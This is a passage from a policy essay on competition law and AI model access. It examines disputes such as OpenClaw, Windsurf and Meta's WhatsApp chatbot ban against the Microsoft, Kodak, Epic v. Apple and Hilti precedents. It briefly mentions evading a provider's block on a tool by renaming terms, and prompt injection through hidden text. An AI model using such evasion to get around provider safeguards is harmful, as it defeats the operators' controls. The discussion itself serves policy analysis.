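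The word "malicious" is harder to defend. These were paying customers using more than Google had planned for, which is a billing problem. On Google's developer forum, in a thread titled *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user blamed his ban on an extension that tracked his quota use. Another said OpenClaw had switched to his Antigravity log-in without telling him. Nobody has verified either claim, but Google later announced that it was automatically restoring access for all affected users. It kept the rule, and its terms name OpenClaw as an example of forbidden software. Google could presumably have protected its servers with a warning and a usage cap.

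Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. The subscription disputes are harder to judge because the draft allows different prices for different kinds of customer.

| Dispute | Likely result under the Vanderbilt draft | A narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Illegal, unless a company about to join OpenAI is not "similarly situated" to other customers | Serve Windsurf until the sale closes, and forbid the use of Claude's output to train rival models |
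| OpenClaw on Claude plans | Legal if outside tools cost more to serve, doubtful for Claude Code inside Zed | Count computing cost towards the plan's limit, whichever tool the customer uses |
| OpenClaw on Antigravity | Limits on heavy use probably legal, a ban on every outside tool doubtful | A warning and a cap before any suspension |

### How far a model resembles a network

The comparison with internet providers works best for managing load. A model provider can measure each customer's use as easily as an internet provider can, so it can adopt a neutral limit like the one Comcast adopted when it began slowing heavy users regardless of which program they ran. A customer whose agent wasted computing power would then reach the limit sooner, and Anthropic wouldn't need to know which agent it was. One commenter on Steinberger's post proposed a similar rule, a rate limit for each log-in.

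Flat-rate plans complicate this because they are affordable only if most people use less than their limit. Another commenter compared OpenClaw to someone with a flat-rate pass for driverless taxis who sends out empty cars on a timer. Lowering everyone's limit would penalise the person who has one busy day a month. These are good reasons to charge more for unattended use, but they apply equally to a provider's own agent when it runs all night.

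A plan that covers only the provider's own tools resembles Telenor's Hungarian packages, which exempted chosen apps from the data allowance. Claude Code's users get tokens for a flat fee, while a rival tool's users may have to pay API prices for the same work. But a megabyte costs a phone company about the same whichever app it serves, whereas Anthropic says that requests from outside tools cost it more. An auditor could check this claim against Anthropic's records of how much text each tool reuses.

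The comparison is weaker for deliberate abuse because attackers, unlike congestion, adapt. Steinberger said that renaming a few terms was enough to get past Anthropic's block on OpenClaw. The Vanderbilt draft is therefore right to ask providers to publish their policies but not their detection methods.

How much warning a customer gets should depend on what she has done. A provider loses little by giving a subscriber who uses a prohibited tool a week to stop, but a week's notice would let a criminal open new accounts. Anthropic's right to act without notice applies in both cases.

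A carrier can also deliver data without reading it, and European rules forbid it to monitor specific content. A model has to process a request to answer it, and an agent may then act on the answer. Providers therefore have to refuse some requests because of their content, and no sensible neutrality rule would stop them. A rule could still require a provider to refuse the same requests from its own agent and from outside agents. That rule would need an exception, since a provider's own product may include protections that outside agents lack, such as the layers Anthropic adds to Claude Cowork to catch hidden instructions. Such a difference would be a real safety reason for giving outside agents fewer powers, but neither Anthropic nor Google made it their main argument in these disputes.

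Model providers also face more competition than local broadband companies did. Brookings concedes that a developer cut off by Anthropic could switch to an OpenAI or Google model that codes equally well, or to a cheap open model from China.

Competition may have helped OpenClaw's users. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered Anthropic's May announcement by offering new business customers two free months of Codex, its coding agent. A month later Anthropic paused its plan. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but competition should produce this kind of response. This pressure may not last, since Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually. Brookings worries that all three big providers will shut out competing apps as they pursue the same business customers.

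Switching also takes time. Windsurf had adapted its default model from Claude and got five days' notice.

### The case against a mandate

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, argues that regulators should not assume AI will develop as earlier platforms did. ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* concerns large platforms that build assistants into their own products, so it applies to model access only by extension. Its main evidence is how quickly market positions change. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from roughly 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. ICLE also argues that the market is less likely to settle on a single winner because investors keep funding new companies and a model's usefulness to one person depends little on how many others use it. Regulators writing a rule now would have to guess which bottlenecks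 will last, and a wrong guess could stop companies from trying products that people would like.

In comments on California's SB 1074, ICLE (2026) also argues that harm to particular competitors is not the same as harm to consumers or to competition. It warns that less efficient companies will use regulation to win advantages they can't earn in the market. In the OpenClaw dispute, for example, if a law had forced Anthropic to honour flat-rate plans for every outside tool, ordinary subscribers would probably have faced higher prices or lower limits to cover the heaviest users' costs.

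Ramzanali and Rajan could answer that chatbot traffic measures consumers' choices rather than developers' dependence on providers, and that three companies receive nearly nine-tenths of API spending. But the leader in API spending has changed too. ICLE's case against a law that binds every model provider regardless of size is the stronger one. Its alternative, applying existing competition law to demonstrably exclusionary conduct, is less satisfactory because a provider can slow a rival's requests in ways that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary overload.

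*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower rule that deals with this. (Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.) The duties would apply only to a provider that many apps depend on and can't cheaply replace, that has kept a lead over its substitutes, and that sells competing apps. An auditor would compare how the provider serves its own products with how it serves similar outside customers in the same region, under the same load and at the same service tier. If outside customers' slowest requests took over 15% longer for a week, or the provider refused their requests that much more often, it would have to show an objective reason.

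Besanson and Celani accept that a provider's own tools may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running in the same data centre, and would adjust for that. They don't explain why the threshold should be 15%. Their method is similar to the one Wehe used to catch mobile carriers slowing video. Like Wehe, it would be better at finding hidden slowing than at settling an open refusal, as in the Windsurf case. Probably no provider would qualify at present, because developers can switch providers easily.

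An April follow-up, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), would require providers to disclose more when they reserve stronger models for certain customers. It also exempts abuse prevention from the equal-service duty. That exemption is necessary, but a provider that relies on it would need to show what the abuse was and why a milder step would not stop it. Otherwise Google could have relied on the exemption in February just by calling its customers' use malicious.

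## Who must prove what in competition law

No neutrality law applies to model providers yet, but competition law already covers them and every other platform. Courts have judged safety justifications under competition law for decades. Judges rarely know for certain whether a restriction is necessary, so a case often depends on which side has the burden of proof. The platform holds most of the evidence, as Comcast did in its case.

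The excluded company must first show that the platform is powerful enough for the law to apply. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against monopolies, reaches a company acting alone only if it has monopoly power or comes dangerously close to it. *United States of America v. Apple, Inc* (Neals, 2025) notes that courts in and around New Jersey infer that power from a market share of 60% or more. European law requires dominance, which courts presume at 50% and seldom find below 40%. Unlike the companies that own phone operating systems, United and Schwab fall well short of these shares in any broad market, so competition law generally lets them refuse agents whatever their reasons.

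### The steps in the Microsoft case

In the 1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened that position indirectly. Programmers could write applications for the browser instead of for Windows, and those applications would run on any computer, so customers would have less reason to buy Windows. (An AI agent that does the same jobs on any phone could weaken a phone's operating system in the same way.) Microsoft had its own browser, Internet Explorer, and used licence terms and technical design to keep Navigator off new computers. The government sued, and in *United States v. Microsoft* the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2001), went through Microsoft's measures one by one. It used a sequence that American courts still follow:

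1. **Harm.** The plaintiff must show that the measure harms competition. The D.C. Circuit added that harm to one competitor is not enough.
2. **Justification.** The company may then offer a reason that has to do with competing on merit, such as a better or safer product, and must support it.
3. **Reply.** The plaintiff may show that the reason is a pretext. Later courts also let the plaintiff show that a less restrictive alternative would serve the same purpose.
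4. **Balancing.** If the reason survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Microsoft's licences forbade computer makers to remove the Internet Explorer icon, change what customers saw when they first switched on the computer, or rearrange the desktop. The ban on removing the icon harmed competition because makers would not install a second browser beside Internet Explorer. Two icons confused novices, who then made expensive support calls. Microsoft denied this, but its own presentations to computer makers had recommended a single icon as less confusing.

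Microsoft then argued that its copyright in Windows let it set any terms it liked. The court replied that a person who owns a baseball bat is still liable for what he does with it. Microsoft also said it wanted to keep Windows "a stable and consistent platform", an argument close to what platforms now call system integrity. Its only evidence was one of its own documents, which complained about computer makers' quality problems. The court rejected the claim because moving an icon does not change the code in Windows, and because the makers paid for the support calls.

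The court upheld one licence term, which let Microsoft stop computer makers from launching a substitute interface that hid the Windows desktop altogether. It considered such an interface a drastic change to Microsoft's product, and thought that banning it had little effect on competition. A platform that restricts agents in several ways should likewise expect to justify each restriction separately.

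The court next considered how Microsoft had built Internet Explorer into Windows. Judges are wary of condemning product design, because ordinary improvements often make a product incompatible with its rivals. The court still ruled against Microsoft for taking the browser off the list of programs that users could uninstall, and for mixing browser code with system code so that deleting the browser code would cripple the system. Microsoft claimed general benefits from integration but never connected them to either step.

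Microsoft won on a third point. Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen Navigator, and here Microsoft gave specific technical reasons. The Windows help and update features, for example, needed components that Navigator did not support. The plaintiffs did not rebut these reasons on appeal, so the D.C. Circuit excused the practice without deciding whether Microsoft really had to override the user's choice. A specific engineering reason can therefore succeed because nobody on the other side has the expertise, or takes the trouble, to test it.

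### Kodak's spare parts

Kodak sold photocopiers and microfilm equipment, and in the mid-1980s it began refusing to supply spare parts to independent repair firms, which often charged less than Kodak. Customers who already owned a Kodak machine could not cheaply switch to another brand. When the repair firms sued, Kodak defended the refusal on quality grounds, arguing that customers would blame its machines for breakdowns caused by outsiders' poor repairs.

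In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury could disbelieve Kodak's claim that it restricted parts sales to independent repair companies because customers would blame its machines for bad repairs. Kodak sold parts to customers who repaired their own machines, although a botched repair by the owner would hurt its reputation just as much. Kodak had also argued that its customers were sophisticated enough to work out the lifetime cost of a copier before buying it, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they couldn't tell a bad repair from a bad machine.

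Kodak lost at trial. On appeal it relied on its patents and copyrights. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, presumed that these were a valid reason for Kodak's policy but let the jury reject them as a pretext. Kodak's parts manager had testified that patents did not cross his mind when the company adopted the policy, and only 65 of the thousands of parts had patents.

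The repair firms showed that Kodak's quality reason did not match how it treated its other customers, and that its patent reason played no part in the decision. Neither finding required proof of what Kodak's executives privately wanted. A phone maker would have the same problem as Kodak if it blocked an agent from consumers' phones as unsafe but let corporate customers run it with the same permissions. It would have to point to a real difference, such as a company's own security staff watching the agent.

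### Why a refusal is hard to challenge

Courts often dismiss a complaint before reaching these steps, relying on the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Federal law required Verizon to share its local telephone lines in New York with rivals. A law firm that used a rival's service claimed that Verizon had handled rivals' orders badly to drive their customers away. Regulators had already penalised Verizon. The Court held that antitrust law added no further duty, because a company may generally choose whom it deals with.

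Neals sets out the Court's three reasons against forcing companies to share with rivals. A company that must share what it builds has less reason to build it, and rivals who can use it have less reason to build their own. Judges would have to set prices and terms, which they do badly. Competitors who have to negotiate with each other may also start to collude.

The main exception comes from a 1985 case in which a company that owned three of the four mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket it had long offered with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at full price. Giving up those sales made sense mainly as a way to weaken the rival. The Supreme Court has since placed the case at or near the limit of liability. Some appeals courts require both a history of dealing and a sacrifice of short-term profit.

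A platform that has never admitted outside agents can usually keep refusing them, even if its security reason is invented, because the court won't ask for a reason. A platform with monopoly power that admits an agent and then cuts it off is more exposed to liability. Unfortunately, this makes cautiously trying out agents riskier than refusing them outright.

Farella Braun + Martel's *How Antitrust and Unfair Competition Laws Affect Platform Providers' Relationships With ISVs* describes two theories that excluded companies have used to try to get round the rule. Under the "essential facilities" theory, a plaintiff argues that a monopolist controls something that rivals can't duplicate and that it could feasibly share. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this theory. Under the lock-in theory, which comes from Kodak, a plaintiff argues that customers did not realise, when they chose the platform,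 how it would limit their later choices. Some developers have won temporary orders to keep their access, but few of these disputes have produced public rulings.

A more promising approach is to show that the platform restricts its customers or developers, rather than merely declining to deal with a rival. Neals relied on this distinction when he let the Justice Department's case against Apple proceed in June 2025. He also cited a Ninth Circuit ruling that month against CoStar, whose software runs many property brokers' own websites. A competitor alleged that the software blocked it from listings the public could see, and the court treated this as a barrier to competition.

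If United had monopoly power, its contract clause might not count as a simple refusal under this distinction, because it forbids passengers to use an agent at all. Schwab's technical block on log-ins looks more like a simple refusal. Yet in both cases the customer can't use the agent. The distinction also favours a platform that builds no interface for software, because such a platform imposes no rule on anyone.

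### Security accepted: Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 because Apple let iPhone users install apps only through its App Store and made developers use its payment system for digital purchases. Apple replied that its review of every app protected users' security and privacy. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the trial judge found that this reason was not a pretext. In April 2023, an appeals court agreed that Epic had not proved an antitrust violation.

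The court accepted Apple's security justification partly because customers could choose Apple's closed system for security or an Android phone for openness, as Weintraub's *Apple Prevails on "Epic" Antitrust Claim* explains. On that view, the closed system is part of what Apple sells.

Epic then had to propose a less restrictive alternative. It pointed to Apple's Mac computers, whose owners can install software from anywhere after Apple has scanned it for malware. The Ninth Circuit held in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* that Epic had failed to prove that this or any other substantially less restrictive system would achieve Apple's aims. The Mac's automated scan has no human reviewer, who might catch a scam that contains no malicious code. Epic suggested adding human review but had not worked out how Apple would be paid for checking apps that other stores sold.

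The standard was demanding, since an alternative had to be "virtually as effective" as Apple's restriction. The American Antitrust Institute's *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* criticises the court for rejecting a system that Apple already used on its Mac computers. Apple's evidence against that system was also weaker than the result suggests. Its software chief testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware, but the trial judge suspected him of stretching the truth, because he first made the claim at trial and had earlier said that he had no data comparing the two systems.

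EFF (2022) had urged the appeals court to give general security reasons no weight. It argued that users have different security needs, which a single compulsory policy prevents the market from meeting, and that Apple applied its policies inconsistently. The inconsistency argument is good, but giving general reasons no weight goes too far, because some protections work only if they apply to every app. For example, reviewers who check only suspicious-looking apps will miss fraudulent apps that look legitimate.

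The "virtually as effective" test would be a serious obstacle for agent makers. No one can eliminate the risk of prompt injection, so a total ban will always be slightly safer than a separate key, a spending cap or a confirmation screen. A platform could defend almost any ban by pointing to the small risk that remains.

Balancing is supposed to deal with this by having courts weigh a small gain in safety against a large loss of competition. It is the least settled step, and the Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple's "Walled Garden" Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust* notes that only some courts have added it. The Ninth Circuit felt bound by precedent to include it but expected it to do little more than confirm the result of the earlier steps. Epic Games (2023) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an alternative must cost the defendant nothing extra, and whether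 a restriction can stand when its harm substantially outweighs its benefit. The Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

### Security disputed: the Justice Department's case

The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024, and 19 states and the District of Columbia have joined the suit. They allege that Apple protects its smartphone monopoly by holding back five kinds of product that would make it easier to change phones: "super apps" that contain many small programs, streamed games, messaging apps, smartwatches and digital wallets. Some of the alleged restrictions would also hamper an AI agent. For example, the plaintiffs say Apple stops rival messaging apps from running in the background and makes it hard to replace Siri with another company's AI assistant.

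Epic mostly attacked the App Store as a whole, but the Justice Department (2024) alleges in part of its amended complaint that Apple invokes privacy and security selectively. None of these allegations has been tested at trial, and Apple has a possible answer to each.

| What the Justice Department alleges | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Mac owners can install software without an Apple store, and the Mac is still safe and secure | A phone holds more sensitive data, and human review adds protection |
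| Texts from iPhones to Android phones go unencrypted, although Apple could let users encrypt them | Encryption between companies needs a standard that both sides trust |
| Apple takes large payments to make Google the default search engine, although it considers other engines more private | Many users want Google, and they can change the setting |
| Shops' apps can use the iPhone's payment antenna to accept cards, but rival wallets can't use it to pay | An app that stores cards creates different risks from one that reads them |
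| Some developers get special permissions that Apple denies to others | Checking developers one by one is a reasonable way to control risk |

The payment allegation is the strongest. It compares two uses of the same hardware, and the Justice Department also quotes an Apple document warning that wider access would "be one way to disable [A]pple [P]ay trivially", which is a concern about competition rather than theft. The Google allegation is the weakest evidence of pretext. It shows that Apple, like most companies, will trade some privacy for money, but a company that is careless about privacy in search can still sincerely want to keep payments safe.

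Neals did not rule on any of this. To survive Apple's motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs needed only a plausible account of harm. Apple must offer "nonpretextual" justifications only later in the case. According to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Apple Inc*, Apple relied on privacy, security and independent design choices in its July 2025 answer.

The antitrust case against Apple may never reach trial. In July 2026, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026) said that Apple had made several offers to settle that year and that the case had no trial date. In September, the Justice Department and the states opposed Apple's request for more time, according to MLex's *Delays in Apple monopolization suit an 'acute concern,' US DOJ, states say* (2026). AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust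 settlement with Apple* (2026) reports that the department was still considering a settlement by mid-October, to the dismay of Epic and other developers. Days later, the two sides were deadlocked over documents from the past year, which the department thought might contain new evidence (AppleInsider, *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection*, 2026).

Apple has meanwhile changed much of what the government complained about. It now has a programme for mini apps, allows streamed games, supports a newer messaging standard and lets other companies' apps use the payment chip. These changes suggest that milder measures were available, much as Comcast's replacement system did. They are not an admission that the restrictions were unnecessary, since Apple was also under pressure from European regulators and may think its phones are now less safe. But if opening the payment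 chip leads to little fraud, it will be hard to argue that a complete ban on rival wallets was ever necessary.

### Objective justification in Europe

Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. The company can defend conduct that would otherwise be abusive by showing an objective justification, meaning that the conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim or that its benefits to consumers offset the harm. It has to raise this defence itself and support it with evidence. The European Commission, which enforces the law, must then show why the defence fails. (The European case over rival chatbots on WhatsApp uses this body of law. The Digital Markets Act, which covers only the largest platforms, has its own exception for measures that protect a system's integrity.)

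Hilti made nail guns that use explosive cartridges to drive nails into concrete and steel. It also sold the cartridges and nails. Two smaller British firms, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti made it hard to buy its cartridges without its nails, and refused to supply cartridges to dealers who might pass them to rival nail makers. In 1987 the Commission fined it 6 million ecus, the currency unit that preceded the euro.

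Hilti said that the rival nails were substandard and that it was protecting users. The claim was serious, because a bad nail fired by an explosive charge can injure someone. In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance pointed out that British law already punished the sale of dangerous products and that Britain had authorities to enforce it. The court said a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous from the market, whether or not it was right about them.

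Hilti's conduct also did not fit its safety justification well. According to Quimbee's *Eurofix-Bauco v. Hilti*, it had not warned customers about the nails, raised its concerns with Eurofix or reported them to any regulator. A company that truly feared injuries would probably have done at least one of these. A narrower safeguard was also available. Eurofix and Bauco held patent licences to make cartridge strips for Hilti's guns, and the European Commission (1987) noted that these licences required the strips to be safe. The British patent authority had approved that condition to protect both the public and Hilti's reputation.

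The Hilti principle only partly fits AI agents. It depends on a competent authority that can act, and few public bodies test agents that shop or book. Hilti was also trying to police products that other people used on building sites, whereas a bank that refuses an agent is guarding its own accounts, often under a legal duty. The principle applies better to a phone maker that keeps a rival's assistant off customers' devices. The test of conduct is still useful there, because a phone maker that has found a dangerous flaw in an agent should have told the agent's developer and warned users.

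The Android Auto case directly concerned access to a platform. Android Auto puts a phone's apps on a car's dashboard screen. Enel X Italia, part of an Italian energy group, asked Google to make it work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google refused, saying at first that Android Auto supported only media and messaging apps because no template (a ready-made screen design) existed for other kinds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), Google later cited security and the need to ration the resources a new template would take. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021, and Google appealed.

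An Italian court asked the EU's highest court for guidance, and the judgment (C-233/23) came in February 2025. European law used to require an excluded company to show that access was indispensable to its business, which is nearly as hard as overcoming *Trinko*. The judges held that this does not apply when the owner has already opened its platform to other companies' apps. Refusing access can then be an abuse even if the app can survive without it, so long as access would make the app more attractive to customers. The judges accepted two excuses:

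- **Security.** Access would compromise the integrity or security of the platform.
- **Technical impossibility.** Some other technical obstacle makes access impossible.

The absence of a template alone is not an excuse. Unless one of the two justifications applies, the owner must develop the template within a reasonable time and may charge an appropriate fee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that a platform's failure to respond to a request may indicate that it has no objective justification, but that the complainant must still show more than theoretical harm to competition.

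Google's security concern may have been real, since an app that distracts a driver can kill someone. The Court of Justice did not decide whether it was, but set out the legal test and left the facts to the Italian court. TRT World reports that Google has since resolved the problem. But Google had changed its stated reason, first citing the missing template and only later security, and Comcast's case mostly lacked this kind of shift. The judges were protecting competition between services on the dashboard rather than a weak company, since Enel X managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations.

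The two systems divide the work roughly as follows:

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the company powerful enough? | Plaintiff proves monopoly power | Authority or plaintiff proves dominance |
| Must it deal with a rival at all? | Usually not | Often yes, once it has opened the platform to others |
| Did the restriction harm competition? | Plaintiff | Authority or plaintiff |
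| Is the safety reason real? | Company supports it, plaintiff rebuts it | Company supports it, authority or plaintiff rebuts it |
| Would a milder measure do? | Plaintiff proves that it would | Company shows that its measure was necessary |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harm? | Plaintiff proves that they don't, where courts ask | Company shows that they do |

The row on milder measures probably matters most for agents. An outsider can propose a confirmation screen but can't easily prove how well it would work inside someone else's system, whereas the platform can test it in a week. The European allocation is better here, although a platform shouldn't have to disprove every conceivable alternative. It seems fair to ask the agent's maker to name a specific measure and the platform to explain, with evidence, why it falls short.

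### Should intent matter?

The D.C. Circuit held in the Microsoft case that courts should look at the effect of a company's conduct and consider intent only where it helps them understand that effect. Courts can test for pretext under this rule without deciding what a company's motive was. Kodak's quality justification failed because it did not explain the company's policy, which could be seen without knowing what its executives intended.

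Internal documents can still show a good deal, especially when the people who made a decision wrote them at the time and about that decision. Bill Gates complained that computer makers were displaying other browsers "in a FAR more prominent way" than Microsoft's, and the court quoted him to show what the licence terms would achieve. In the Epic litigation, a judge ordered Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, and Apple responded by showing a full-screen warning to users who followed such a link. Apple employees had discussed how to make the wording of this seemingly prudent warning scarier, and the judge cited their messages when she held Apple in contempt in April 2025. Apple (2026) reprints her order in a filing to the Supreme Court.

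Documents can mislead too. A sales manager may boast that a rule will crush a rival when the security team wrote it for other reasons and never consulted him. Companies also learn to put less in writing. In the search case that the government won against Google in 2024, Judge Amit Mehta remarked on how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. If courts relied heavily on internal documents, they would put candid companies at a disadvantage to those with careful lawyers.

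A bad motive can also accompany a good rule. Suppose a phone maker stops agents from reading one-time login codes, and an executive writes in an email that this will finish off Meta's Muse. The rule protects people from an attack that Brave demonstrated against Comet. If a court struck it down because of the email, users would lose that protection, while a competitor whose executives had written no such email could keep the identical rule. In 2000, when repair firms sued Xerox for withholding patented spare parts, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, similarly refused to examine Xerox's motives and declined to follow the Ninth Circuit's Kodak ruling.

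Looking only at effects has the opposite weakness, because it can condemn real protection. The harm from excluding a rival is fairly easy to see, since customers lose a product they wanted and prices may rise. Thefts that a rule prevented leave no record, so a court that compares the two will tend to undervalue security, especially against a new kind of attack with no history of losses. A platform that acted early and in good faith could lose its case because it prevented the attacks that would have been its evidence. But if courts did not weigh harm against protection, any trace of protection would excuse any amount of exclusion, which was Epic's complaint to the Supreme Court.

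Intent is most useful for deciding how much to trust a platform when the technical evidence is uncertain. Security engineers sometimes have to act on judgement before they have data, and a court should give them some deference if the company treated similar risks alike and recorded the danger when it made the rule. If the documents show that the company was thinking about a rival, the court shouldn't strike the rule down for that reason alone, but it should stop relying on the engineers' judgement and ask for tests, incident records and a trial of a milder measure.

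## Rules that spare the owner's own product: AI assistants on WhatsApp

Internal documents usually come out only in a lawsuit, and outsiders rarely have the expertise to contest an engineering reason. It is much easier to check whether a platform's own product has to obey the rule that restricts its rivals. In October 2025 Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, its messaging service, saying that they strained its systems, but it kept its own assistant, Meta AI.

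Under the equal-treatment test, a rule aimed at a risk should also apply to the owner's product wherever that product carries the same risk. The rule can take different forms for different products. For example, a bank might require a confirmation screen for payments by outside agents and build a spending cap into its own assistant, which would be fair if the two measures prevented losses about equally well.

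The test detects only favouritism. A platform that bans every agent, including its own, passes even if the ban is pointless. A platform with no assistant of its own also passes, but the same comparison can be made with a partner's product. If Schwab let Claude move clients' money but refused every other agent, it would have to explain what made Claude safer.

### Good and bad reasons for an exemption

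Sometimes the owner's product really is less risky. But a reason that is good for one risk may be irrelevant to another.

| Reason for the exemption | A risk it answers | A risk it does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wrote and tested the code | Hidden malware | Load on servers, because familiar code uses as much capacity as unfamiliar code |
| The owner controls the product directly | A fault that someone must repair within minutes | Prompt injection, which can succeed before anyone notices |
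| The product takes a different technical route | Shared passwords, if the owner's assistant never needs one | Any danger at a point that both routes pass through |

Safety claims based on the technical route an assistant uses need the most checking, because the platform owner decides who may use which route. Suppose a phone maker's assistant reads the screen through a protected channel, while rivals have to use screenshots in which attackers can hide text. The maker's assistant is safer, but only because the maker kept the channel for itself. The maker may have good reason to do so, since the channel could expose private data, but it has to justify closing the channel to rivals, and it can't do that by pointing to the danger of screenshots.

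Bad reasons for exempting the owner's assistant from a rule depend only on who owns it. Calling the assistant a feature of the service is a bad reason because the same is true of anything the owner builds in. The owner may also say that its assistant pays no access fee because the company would be billing itself. This matters little if the fee is small, but a large fee burdens only rivals.

### How Meta opened WhatsApp and then closed it

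Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API, which a shop might use to confirm orders. Meta opened it to businesses of every size in May 2022, and AI assistants soon followed. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, lists the arrivals of the Spanish assistant Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in the autumn of 2024, ChatGPT that December and Perplexity in April 2025. Some of the assistants were agents, such as Poke, made by the Californian start-up Interaction, which connects to a user's email and calendar and can reschedule a meeting or book a trip after a short exchange of texts.

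Meta encouraged developers to build AI assistants for WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) found that Meta had published material to help them and had charged them for conversations until November 2024. Luzia's maker, Elcano, at first paid about $5,000 a month, and a little over a year later its payments had passed $1 million. Meta then made service messages, which include an assistant's replies to users' questions, free for all businesses. Its announcement expressly included "AI-enabled conversational experiences".

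In March 2025 Meta began adding its own assistant to WhatsApp in Europe, with a button on the main screen and a place in the search bar. On 15 October it changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface. AI providers could no longer use the interface when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer, and Meta alone would decide when this applied. A restaurant could still use AI to take orders. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which said that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp, announced that it would leave.

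### Meta's reasons

A Meta spokesperson said in December that the arrival of chatbots had "put a strain on our systems" and that Meta had not built them for that use, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta repeated the point in February, according to Law360's *EU Moves To Block Meta's WhatsApp Restriction On AI Rivals*. The reason is plausible, since a customer asking a shop about a delivery might need three replies, while someone chatting with an assistant could get 50 in an evening.

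Neither statement gave a figure for the strain, and the ban was badly designed to relieve it because it depended on a service's main purpose, not on how many messages it sent. Poke, which was only starting out in Europe, had to leave along with ChatGPT, while a large retailer's support bot could stay however busy it was. Comcast's congestion defence had the same weakness, but Comcast could at least argue that it used uploads to estimate congestion. Meta had no need to estimate, since it had billed chatbots for their conversations until a year earlier and must have been able to count them.

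The ban's boundary also fell almost exactly where competition with Meta AI began. There is an innocent explanation, since general assistants probably do attract the longest conversations. But Meta found room for an assistant with more users. In Italy in November 2025, between 500,000 and a million people a day used Meta AI on WhatsApp, against 50,000 to 500,000 for ChatGPT. (The authority published ranges to protect business secrets.)

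Meta's best answer would be that Meta AI is built into the app, so it may put no load on the business interface. That would justify the exemption if the chatbots overloaded the interface, but not if they overloaded servers that carry everyone's messages. It is also unclear whether Meta AI avoids the interface, because Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* describes the policy as still letting Meta's own AI services use it.

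Before the ban took effect, OpenAI offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message. The Italian authority found that neither approach produced a result. Elcano told the authority that Meta's reasons for the exclusion were competitive, not operational. Elcano was not impartial, but a company short of capacity would normally be interested in a customer's offer to help pay for more.

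Meta also argued that the ban did little harm because people can find AI assistants in app stores and on websites. Total Telecom's *Let third party AI assistants access WhatsApp, EU tells Meta* quotes Meta's view that the interface is not "a key distribution channel for these chatbots". The argument is reasonable for OpenAI, whose chatbot was already the most popular in the world before it joined WhatsApp, and Gemini, Grok and Claude have never been on WhatsApp. It is weaker for Luzia, which launched through messaging apps. When Elcano tried in 2024 to move Luzia's WhatsApp users to an app of its own, monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. Even OpenAI reported that most of its WhatsApp users were new to ChatGPT and that few switched to its app when prompted.

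### Three regulators

Italy acted first because it was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to that case in November 2025. On 24 December, the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) announced an order for Meta to suspend the terms while the investigation continued. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, imposed a similar order in January 2026, with a daily fine of 250,000 reais, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Users in both countries kept access to rival assistants.

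The European Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which sets out the preliminary case against a company and gives it a chance to reply. The Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026) summarises the case that WhatsApp was likely to be dominant among messaging apps and that Meta was likely to be abusing its position by refusing access to rivals.

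Meta replied on 2 March. Two days later it lifted the ban but began charging rival assistants for each message. The Commission sent further objections on 15 April, taking the view that the fee had much the same effect as the ban. It also took over the Italian part of the case, as European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach* notes. After a hearing in May, Meta offered a month of free access while the two sides discussed a settlement.

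On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. Meta must keep those terms until the investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order expires in June 2029 at the latest. It was the second such order under the EU's current enforcement rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

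### Why the fee counted as a ban

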